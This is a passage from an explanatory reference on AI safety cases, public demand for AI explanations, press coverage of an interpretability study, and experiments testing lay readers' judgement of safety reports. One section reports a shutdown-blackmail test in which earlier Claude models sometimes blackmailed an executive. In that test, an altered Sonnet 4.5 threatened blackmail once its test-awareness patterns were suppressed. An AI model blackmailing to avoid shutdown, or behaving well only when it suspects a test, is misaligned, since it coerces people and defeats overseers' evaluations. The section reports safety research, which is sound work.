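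The Nimrod shows how bad a safety case can be, but not how often this happens. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, dismiss some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only ever write them at the end of development, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They add that most safety activities, like safety cases, have not been shown to be effective or worth their cost. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges the related criticism that safety cases give false assurance when they are very hard to write or review well.

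A biased writer does less damage if the reader is sceptical. According to a message by Andrew Rae on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson has suggested that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Ladkin, in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer from the same bias. In another post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor observed that companies present the same arguments under both systems, and saw no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. These are the impressions of people who know the field, who might not notice a bias they shared with the assessors.

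An official who reads a safety case carefully may still miss risks that the developer didn't list. In the cyber case, she might check all three steps of the attack but never ask whether an attacker could skip them by tricking an employee into sending the records.

Developers can reduce the bias by recording objections in the case itself. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and John Rushby ask them to search systematically for reasons each claim might be false, and to document these with the replies. They also propose a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the main claim. The RobotCorp team followed this approach and listed 18 objections with their status and severity, but had resolved only one. For a lay reader, such a list may be the most useful page in a safety case, because she can go straight to the unanswered objections that the developer calls serious.

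The developer still chooses which objections to list, and may prefer those it can answer. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that these reviewers usually take part only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. In their earlier paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues recommend using outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws.

Some AI researchers want reviewers to read a second document, called a risk case, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases. But they also note that risk cases were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against using the two together.

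### Starting from the dangers

Feakins and colleagues want developers to start work on safety cases much earlier. They complain that safety cases for AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because the developer found nothing wrong with it. They argue that in aviation, a design is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

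Under the proposal, a developer begins by identifying hazards, or potential sources of harm. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, then removes the hazard or reduces the risk. Somebody must take responsibility for accepting whatever risk remains. The developer records all this in a hazard log and continues until it retires the system. The safety case explains and justifies these decisions.

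A hazard log written before the test results come in should make it harder for a developer to build an argument around favourable results, because the developer has to address the dangers already listed. An official can also simply check whether the safety case deals with every hazard in the log. This check can't catch a danger that nobody listed, which is how the Nimrod's safety case failed.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for their effect on how developers think, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides object to a document written at the end to justify a decision, so they may disagree less than it seems. The reform paper illustrates its proposal with a sample argument about deceptive models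 and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but doesn't test whether readers would judge this kind of case any better.

### Diagrams and prose

Engineers often present a safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used format, the main claim is at the top, smaller claims branch off below it, and each branch ends in a reference to evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) explains that developers can also use ordinary prose, or structured prose, which follows a fixed format to reduce wordiness and ambiguity.

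Supporters of diagrams say diagrams are easier to understand than free text. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) argues that free text can lead people to interpret the same argument differently, and reports that companies using Goal Structuring Notation find it improves comprehension. Those companies' engineers use the notation at work, so their experience is weak evidence that an official seeing it for the first time would understand it.

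No known experiment has given some readers a diagram and others the same argument in prose, then tested their understanding, though a thorough search might find one. Researchers could prepare the two versions fairly easily, because the standard for the diagram notation includes guidelines for turning structured prose into a diagram. This lack of testing would not be unusual in the field. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found that people who propose ways of calculating confidence usually offer an example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment.

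A diagram might help an official notice the argument in line 2 of the cyber case, because the argument would have its own box between the claim and the evidence. But if the box were missing, she would notice only if she knew it should be there. The published cyber case that Feakins and colleagues criticised left out an argument, even though it used a notation that separates claims, arguments and evidence.

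Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues use both formats. In one of their tests, they ask the decision-maker to retell part of the formal structure as a story in her own words. This would show whether she had understood the contents of the boxes or only followed the lines between them.

### Who reads them now

The European Commission has had powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026, and California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI. Companies have begun to write documents with such rules in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models and serious risks that come under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May 2026, it said that the framework included practices beyond what the law requires, and that a separate document remained the foundation of its approach.

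An official who reads the governance framework therefore learns how OpenAI manages risk in general, but not whether a particular model is safe. For that she needs evidence about the model, perhaps from an outside auditor. If she receives only the auditor's conclusion, she can apply the conditions for warranted deference by asking what the auditor examined, what it could not examine, and which claims would fail if the auditor were wrong. An auditor could also examine the official's decision, using her Personal Understanding Statement to see whether she judged her understanding sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient, and where she had relied on others.

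OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns reading and deciding to different people. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

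According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review each safety case, including a research director or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the training run. If each of three managers accepted 90% of sound cases and 50% of flawed ones, and they judged independently, all three would accept about 73% of the sound cases and 13% of the flawed ones. The gap between the two rates would grow from 40 percentage points to about 60. But if all three relied on the same engineer's summary, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the extra readers would add little.

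Some of these managers would also be in charge of the training run, so would have a reason to want it to continue. OpenAI proposes to make them answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. That could help if approving a bad case is at least as bad for a manager as delaying a model.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. Feakins and colleagues complained about almost the opposite gap, that developers considered release but neglected training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before it could move from internal use to the public. The post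 says that the advisory group and the board committee "may" be involved in these judgements, so readers can't tell from it who read the case for any particular model.

OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, which come from its own internal code. If a company reported that its model was still below the limit, an official who had only the company's score couldn't tell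 whether a safety case was due.

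## What the public wants explained, may demand and reads in the news

Unlike officials, members of the public usually can't delay a system until its developer explains it, but they tell researchers that explanations matter to them. In seven studies, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues asked 2,475 people in the United States and Britain about this (*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

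The paper came out just before ChatGPT did, so most participants were judging systems they had only heard about. By August 2025, nearly half of Americans said they had heard "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI, up from just over a third a year earlier, according to the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker, Wave 3* (2025). No known survey from 2025 or 2026 repeats Nussberger and colleagues' questions, so their results are best read as a record of what people wanted before ChatGPT was released.

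### What people want explained

In the first study, 170 Americans read short descriptions of 20 uses of AI. The researchers told them that an AI was "explainable" if someone could explain its decisions in non-technical terms. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for each AI to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures.

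Half of the participants read that the AI made the decision, and the other half read that it only made a recommendation to a person. Both groups wanted an explanation. Telling participants that a person would decide, a reassurance companies often give, made no detectable difference.

Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave explanations average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. Both groups rated explanations about 1.5 points higher when the stakes were high rather than low, and almost 0.6 points higher when the AI was handing out something scarce. Because scarcity and high stakes mostly occurred together in these examples, the researchers varied them separately in an experiment with 84 people. Each person rated five uses, such as deciding who gets a vaccine, in four versions that combined high or low stakes with high or low scarcity. High stakes added 0.85 points and scarcity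 added 0.49, and neither effect depended on the other.

Scarcity probably matters because giving something to one person means another goes without, so people want to know that the allocation was fair. Nussberger and colleagues mention a case from the Covid-19 pandemic in which administrators got vaccines before frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", which was in fact a fairly simple formula written by hand. If anyone had been able to demand an explanation, that excuse would soon have failed.

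### When an explanation costs accuracy

People can say explanations are important without giving anything up for them, so two of the studies made participants trade explainability against accuracy. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanations most.

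The preference for accuracy was mild. In the larger of the two studies, with 1,344 Americans, the average answer was 0.32 points on the accuracy side of the midpoint. The standard deviation was about 1.4 points (calculated here from the paper's test statistics), so many people probably leaned the other way. The effects of stakes and scarcity were even smaller in this study. Participants read that both could be high or low, but each judged only one combination, so the contrast was less obvious.

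The wording may also have biased the answers. The instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, and Nussberger and colleagues accept that this could have made accuracy sound more valuable. The slider had a worse problem, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it is explained.

A more basic objection is that the researchers told participants how accurate each system was. A prisoner whose parole depends on a program can only rely on what the people who sell or use it say about its accuracy. An explanation is partly a way for him to check that accuracy, for example by showing that the program has mixed up his record with somebody else's. People have much less reason to want an explanation once they are certain a system is accurate. The slider doesn't measure how people would choose between a system that its developer calls 95% accurate and a slightly less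 accurate one that outsiders can examine.

Some evidence suggests that people want explanations for other reasons too. In another study, 261 Americans rated the importance of explanations for systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose but never dropped below 3.72. Participants still wanted to understand a system that was right 90% of the time, although a system that wrongly refuses one person in ten still gives many people reason to complain.

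Nussberger and colleagues worry about what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "intellectual debt", the habit of using answers now and leaving the explanation for later. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing why it works can't foresee how it will interact with another drug. Their participants were most willing to accept answers without explanations where an unexpected failure would do the most damage.

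### What people think a chatbot does

People often have a mistaken idea of how an AI system works before they read any explanation of it. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and published the data, which *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyzes. Of those surveyed, 86% knew that chatbots answer questions with text, but only 39% knew that the systems learn by reading huge amounts of text, and 33% thought that programmers had written rules for how the systems write.

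The survey also included a question about what an AI is doing when it answers a question. The table's third column is an illustration, not a survey result.

| What people think the AI is doing | Share | How they might explain a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | The database contains an error |
| Guessing the next words from learned patterns | 28% | The patterns led to something plausible but false |
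| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Somebody wrote a false response |
| Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% | That person made a mistake or lied |

Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people how they work. Regular users chose the right answer 27% of the time. Only 51% of all respondents knew that "hallucination" means making things up, and non-users (52%) did about as well as users (49%).

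The survey may exaggerate the confusion. The four shares add up to 100%, so people who had no idea presumably guessed. Some chatbots also search the web before they answer, so "looking up" is not always wrong.

A person with the wrong idea of how a chatbot works can misunderstand a correct explanation. Suppose an expert witness tells a jury that nobody at the company wrote the chatbot's dangerous advice. To a juror who thinks chatbots follow a script, this sounds like a lie or an evasion. A juror who thinks they look up answers in a database may accept it and then ask why the company didn't check the entries, which would be a reasonable question if the chatbot worked that way.

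An experiment may not correct the mistake. Anthropic's post *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes one on its chatbot, Claude. Researchers gave Claude the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". They had found an internal pattern for "spider" partway through Claude's calculation, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6".

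A reader who thinks Claude looks up its answers can easily explain this result by supposing that the researchers changed the search term and Claude fetched the record for ants. Since the result fits her view, she has no reason to give it up. The view will mislead her later, when she expects a chatbot to give no answer if it has no record, because the chatbot may well invent one.

Readers who believe that programmers wrote the rules an AI system follows will have trouble with safety cases. A simple rule gives the same result every time, so one successful test seems enough and 300 seem excessive. These readers won't see why 300 tests without a failure still leave room for a failure rate of 1%.

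The answer the pollsters counted as correct can mislead people too. Anthropic reports that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it picks the rhyme word before writing the line. Someone who has learned that chatbots only guess the next word might dismiss this as hype, but the two descriptions are compatible. Claude produces one word at a time, and what it has already worked out affects which word comes next.

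No known experiment has measured how such beliefs change the way people read an interpretability report, so these are predictions. Developers could test them easily by asking readers how they think a chatbot works before showing them the report. They could also state plainly at the start of the report that nobody wrote the chatbot's answer in advance.

### A refused phone contract

People in the European Union can sometimes demand an explanation of a decision about themselves. In the leading case, a phone company refused a €10-a-month mobile contract to a woman in Austria, called CK in the court papers. It refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had judged by automated means that she was not creditworthy enough.

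CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost. The company had told CK only that certain social and demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". That didn't tell her which facts counted against her, and according to a Vienna court, the information she received even suggested her credit was good.

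When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company had to give her. The expert said this included her data, the mathematical formula and the value the company had assigned her for each factor. The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores it had calculated in the same way in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

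The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's main privacy law) requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges added that the complexity of a company's system doesn't excuse the company from giving an explanation.

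The judges reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people use their legal right to contest an automated decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

A small invented example shows why this might help her more than a formula. Suppose applicants need 580 points, and the company calculates:

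score = 600 − 40 × late payments + 2 × years at current address

CK has one late payment on file and has lived at her address for five years, so she scores 600 − 40 + 10 = 570. A real formula could have hundreds of terms, and she would learn little from reading it. If the company tells her that she would have scored 610 without the late payment, and she has never paid late, she knows to dispute that record.

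But the company could just as truthfully have told her that with ten years at the same address she would have scored exactly 580 and got the contract. A company that didn't want to discuss its use of addresses could mention only the late payment. The right to an intelligible explanation is therefore not a right to a complete one, and a reader could easily confuse the two.

CK also can't tell from the explanation whether the company used this formula. The expert's list of other scores would have helped her check, but it involves other people's data. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A national law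 can't rule out access in every case involving a trade secret. So CK gets an explanation she can understand, and an official may see the material needed to check it. This division seems sensible, provided the official can do the checking.

The right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on the person asking. Someone who merely wants to know whether a chatbot is safe has no claim under it.

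Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also allows people to ask for a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision that seriously affected them and the part that certain high-risk AI systems played in it. This right was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but later changes to the dates for high-risk systems may affect when people can use it. It too concerns single decisions, so it would not give anybody access to a safety case.

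### From a research paper to a headline

Most people will never ask a company for an explanation. They will read about AI research in the news, and may see only a few words in a headline.

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic published the research that includes the spider experiment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. The researchers calculate how a slight change to the model's internal state partway through would alter its final state, and so the words it might produce then or later. They average this over a thousand texts:

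J = average of (change in final state ÷ change in intermediate state)

Applying J to the model's state at any moment gives a ranked list of the words the model is disposed to say. The researchers call the patterns behind these words the J-space. It contains only a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero.

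The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe the brain uses to share information among its parts. On this theory, people are conscious of whatever enters the workspace, meaning they can report it and reason with it. Philosophers call this access consciousness and distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences. The researchers claim to have found something like access consciousness and take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They say the lens is imperfect and finds only concepts the model can express as a single token (a word or part of one). They also say Claude's workspace lacks the looping signals found in the brain's.

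The headlines varied in how much of this caution they kept. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) and Martindale's *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (2026) attributed the claim to the company. Tahir's *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Anthropic researchers find Claude has a hidden 'thinking' workspace* presented it as a discovery, with quotation marks as the only sign of doubt. Tom's Guide's headline began *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* and continued with the claim that the AI "has created its own brain space".

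Two outlets put consciousness in the headline. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна published *Усередині Claude знайшли аналог людської свідомості* ("An analogue of human consciousness has been found inside Claude"). In China, 刘 (2026) wrote *AI开始有意识了吗？* ("Has AI begun to be conscious?").

The most important qualification, that the findings don't prove consciousness, often appeared further down in the articles. Axios noted that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times but that Anthropic does not go so far as to call its models conscious. The Indian Express reported that the company denied the findings prove consciousness. 刘 wrote that this was the point readers were most likely to get wrong, and explained that a similar structure doesn't mean the model has feelings. But that explanation comes near the end, long after the question in the headline, so a reader who stopped early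 would have missed it. The article also doesn't mention that the lens is imperfect.

### Where the strong words came from

Many of the words the journalists used were Anthropic's. The table shows phrases from the headlines beside the company's own.

| In the headline | From Anthropic |
|---|---|
| "read Claude's 'thoughts'" (Martindale) | "we can read some of these hidden thoughts directly" |
| "hidden 'mind'" (Tahir) | "how Claude's mind works" |
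| "thinking, but not telling us" (Tom's Guide) | The same words, in the company's video |
| "created its own brain space" (Tom's Guide) | A structure that "emerged on its own" during training |
| An analogue of human consciousness (РБК-Україна) | An organisation "reminiscent of our own minds" |

In the first three rows, the journalists repeated what the company said and sometimes added quotation marks, which made the claim more cautious. The last two headlines go further than Anthropic did. The first of them says the AI "created" a structure, though the structure emerged in training. The other leaves out the distinction between the two kinds of consciousness, on which the company's claim depends.

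The video shows how a true account can still mislead. The researchers told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed "bridge" and "California". According to Axios, the narration describes Claude as copying while "behind the scenes its J-Space told a different story". This makes it sound as if Claude had a secret, when it was doing what the researchers had asked. Some viewers will be ready to believe that it did. In a September 2025 poll of 353 American adults, Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 37% thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, and 47% thought it didn't.

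Critics think the company chose this emphasis for commercial reasons. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* argues that hints of consciousness attract talented staff and encourage customers to bond with the product. Its author expects that the paper will never go through peer review, and complains that the difference between research and press releases is getting "thinner and thinner". That complaint fits the evidence here. A university's press office usually summarises work that a journal has accepted, but Anthropic did the research, published it, wrote the summary and made the video, so nobody outside the company had to approve the wording.

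A commercial motive doesn't make the findings false, and Anthropic did invite outsiders to comment. One of them, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on another model. Dehaene and Naccache are two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory that Anthropic borrowed. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report several close similarities to the human workspace, and Anthropic's researchers revised their own report partly in response to the pair's questions. The outside review is a real check, though the company chose the reviewers. It also seems to have reached few general readers, who saw only the headline and perhaps the video.

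### A blackmail test and its caveats

The same research contains a result that matters more for safety, from a blackmail test that Anthropic had used before. The company had already described a version of the test in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. In this version, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down, which gives it both a reason to blackmail him and the means. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed him, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never does.

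Anthropic's researchers used the lens to see what happened inside Sonnet 4.5 as it read the emails. Before the model wrote anything, the lens's list included "fake" and "fictional", along with "leverage" and "blackmail". When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being in a test and ran the scenario again, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic calls this concerning and concludes that the model's earlier good behaviour "may have been driven in part" by its awareness that it was in a test.

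Readers need four facts to judge this result. The researchers designed the scenario to tempt the model into blackmail, the unaltered model never attempted it, the threats came only after the researchers had altered the model's internal state, and even then the model usually didn't make them. Despite its headline, РБК-Україна reported nearly all of this. It also reported that the altered model attempted blackmail in 7% of cases, a figure Anthropic's post leaves out. But it stated as fact that Claude refused because it recognised the test, when this was only a possible cause.

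*Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, says in its summary that Claude made the threat once the researchers had erased the patterns, but leaves out that this happened only some of the time. Yet it explains why the result matters better than most of the coverage does. It argues that if models can recognise a safety test, the test may measure how good they are at exams rather than what they value. It accuses Anthropic of playing this down in favour of the more appealing story about an inner life.

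The accusation is partly fair. Anthropic's post mentions near the top that the lens can show when Claude notices a test, but it explains what happened when the researchers removed that awareness only after several sections on the workspace. Some news coverage omits that result. 刘 discusses the possibility of monitoring a model's inner thoughts but doesn't mention the blackmail test.

As with the "deception" feature, the result is convincing only if switching off unrelated patterns doesn't have the same effect. Anthropic's post doesn't describe such a comparison, and a journalist with no technical training could have asked about it.

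The caveat that a test was artificial can also mislead readers here. It is a reason for more concern about Sonnet 4.5, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. Readers tend to take the caveat as reassurance, which is often right when the result was alarming. But "the scenario was contrived" weakens both the evidence that the earlier models were dangerous and the evidence that Sonnet 4.5 is safe. A reporter who repeats it without explaining which conclusion it affects may reassure readers when it should concern them.

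## How to test a report on lay readers

Researchers could measure calibrated acceptance directly by giving lay readers documents, some with planted flaws. It is often hard to tell whether a real safety case is sound, but a researcher who plants a flaw in a sound one knows which copy readers should reject. Each reader would receive one of four documents at random: the sound or flawed copy, in a version that is easy or hard for a lay reader to check.

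Psychologists have already used planted flaws to test jurors. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, had 248 jury-eligible adults read a case summary in which an expert described a study. Depending on the version, the study was valid, lacked a control group, had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or was open to bias from the experimenter. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) used the same four versions with 223 people, who rated the valid study above the one without a control group but not above the other two flawed ones.

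Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* quotes a research summary saying that mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence at a trial than outside one, perhaps because they assumed that admitted evidence was valid. Readers of a published safety case may similarly assume that a regulator has checked it.

### Planting the flaw

The table gives three plausible flaws, using the cyber case and the "deception" feature from earlier in this reference. The figures are invented.

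| Flaw | Sound copy | Flawed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that does not bear on the claim | With its safeguards removed, the model tried the attack 200 times and never reached the right machine | The model refused 200 requests to carry out the attack |
| Missing comparison | False answers fell from 80 to 15 with the feature off, and stayed at 79 with an unrelated feature off | False answers fell from 80 to 15 with the feature off |
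| Conclusion wider than the tests | The model cannot carry out this attack on networks like the replica | The model cannot carry out cyberattacks |

The refusals don't show that the model is incapable of the task, because an attacker might find a prompt that gets it to comply. If the mock-juror results apply here, readers will notice the missing comparison most often, since it resembles a missing control group. Xuan and colleagues found that people readily read too much into accurate explanations, so the overbroad conclusion may be harder to spot. Researchers should report results for each flaw separately, because an average could hide a flaw that nobody finds.

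The two copies have to match in length, tone and jargon, or readers could reject one just because it is clumsier. Specialists who don't know which copy is which should confirm that the flaw defeats the claim and that the sound copy has no serious flaw.

The planted flaws should also resemble real ones. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reasoning for right and wrong puzzle answers, then catalogued the flaws in the reasoning. Of 60 pieces of reasoning for wrong answers, 17% left out evidence, 43% contained false evidence and 50% drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The researchers chose the items with wrong answers for their experiment to reflect that mix. Designers of a safety-case experiment could start with flaws identified in published criticism, such as the missing argument that Feakins and colleagues found in a real cyber case.

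Both versions of the report should contain the same facts. In the version that is easy to check, a small table beside the claim shows what the testers tried, whether the safeguards were on and how often the model succeeded. In the hard version, these facts are scattered through a technical appendix that few lay readers could use. If researchers left the facts out of the hard version, no reader could find the flaw, and the experiment would measure the effect of disclosing the facts instead of the effect of making them easy to check.

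Every document also has to appear in all four forms, so that differences between documents aren't mistaken for effects of the form. In an earlier study of 1,002 people in India, participants got better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing an online game. But everyone had rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) swapped the sets for about half of their 150 Indian participants and found no detectable improvement.

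### What to ask the readers

Each reader restates the argument, predicts what would follow in a new case, looks for a flaw, and accepts or rejects the claim.

To restate the cyber safety case, a lay reader has to explain why the model cannot copy the records if it fails to reach the right machine. Someone who doesn't know which version she read marks her answer. Because she could pass by repeating phrases from the document, the researchers should also ask her which questions it leaves open.

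For the prediction question, testers might ask readers what would follow if the model reached the right machine once in a further test. The correct answer is that this result would remove the support for the claim but would not prove it false, because the model might still fail to get the records out. A reader who has only memorised the conclusion is unlikely to work out both parts of that answer.

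The researchers then ask whether anything undermines the conclusion and, if so, what. They also ask readers of the sound copy this question, so that people who object to everything don't score well.

A test should measure whether readers accept the document separately from whether they notice its weaknesses, because a reader can notice a weakness and still approve the document. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, jury-eligible participants rated stronger expert evidence as stronger, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect this difference. A small payment for accepting sound documents and rejecting flawed ones would give readers some reason to decide carefully.

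### Why ratings cannot replace the decision

Asking readers how far they trust a document or how satisfied they are with it would take much less effort. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether researchers who relied on such ratings would choose the better type of explanation. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal contained more than a certain share of fat. The AI explained its judgments either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 65 people made the decision themselves with the help of its advice and explanations.

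| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when deciding for oneself (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people made their own decisions, they trusted the AI more if it explained its answers with a list of ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. But they corrected more of the AI's mistakes when it showed them similar meals. A designer who chose by trust and preference would have picked the explanation that helped people correct fewer mistakes.

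The experiments also count against relying on prediction, the second of the four tasks above. People who predicted the AI's decisions did equally well with both explanations, so that test didn't reveal the difference in how many mistakes people would correct. Buçinca and colleagues think a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. Prediction can't show whether readers would accept a flawed document, though it can help explain why they did.

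The order of the questions may also matter. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction experiment. The sample was tiny and mostly graduate students, so thinking aloud may not have been the cause. But someone who has just spent ten minutes looking for a flaw no longer reads as an ordinary reader would, so at least half of the participants should accept or reject the document before they answer anything else.

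Later experiments found similar conflicts, with readers preferring the less useful format. Wang and colleagues gave 204 people AI-written reasoning about puzzles, as either text or a diagram of the argument. A third of the reasoning led to a wrong answer. On word puzzles, people with diagrams followed the wrong reasoning about 14 percentage points less often than people with text, but were less satisfied. On visual puzzles, people with diagrams were more satisfied but made worse use of the reasoning.

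A safety case is an argument in words, so this is modest evidence for presenting it as a diagram. But the diagrams may have helped partly by making readers more suspicious in general. They did more to stop people who enjoy hard thinking from following wrong reasoning, but also made those people reject more of the right reasoning.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 Americans learn when people should start claiming their state pension. Useful explanations gave a reason, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Empty ones only said that the recommended age would pay the most. On a later test, readers of useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average and readers of empty ones by 3.05, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI. In the team's earlier study of chess puzzles, *Not All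 Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations also improved performance but not ratings. In the bar exam experiment by Correll and colleagues, people who saw the most irrelevant detail were the most satisfied with the explanation of a discriminatory model (34.2 on a combined scale, against 26.4 for the others).

Readers' ratings can provide some information about their understanding. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found that people's ratings of how predictable a system seemed helped to forecast whether they would predict it correctly. In the pension study, people who found the explanations more helpful made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). But they had seen their errors on the test before they gave the ratings, so they may partly have been reporting their own scores. Even when ratings identify which readers understood, they may not identify which document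 is better. In the pension study, ratings were more closely related to people's scores than to the quality of the explanations.

### Good judgement and leniency

Suppose the experiment produces these results:

| | Version A, hard to check | Version B, easy to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sound copies accepted | 80% | 70% |
| Flawed copies accepted | 70% | 30% |
| Difference | 10 points | 40 points |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.32 | 1.05 |

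Readers accept Version A more often, so a developer who measured only acceptance would publish it, even though Version B is far better at helping readers tell good documents from bad.

The last row comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who accept or reject advice from an AI. In this model, each document leaves the reader with an impression of how sound it is, and she accepts it if the impression is strong enough. Sound documents make a better impression on average, but the impressions overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

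d′ = z(share of sound copies accepted) − z(share of flawed copies accepted)

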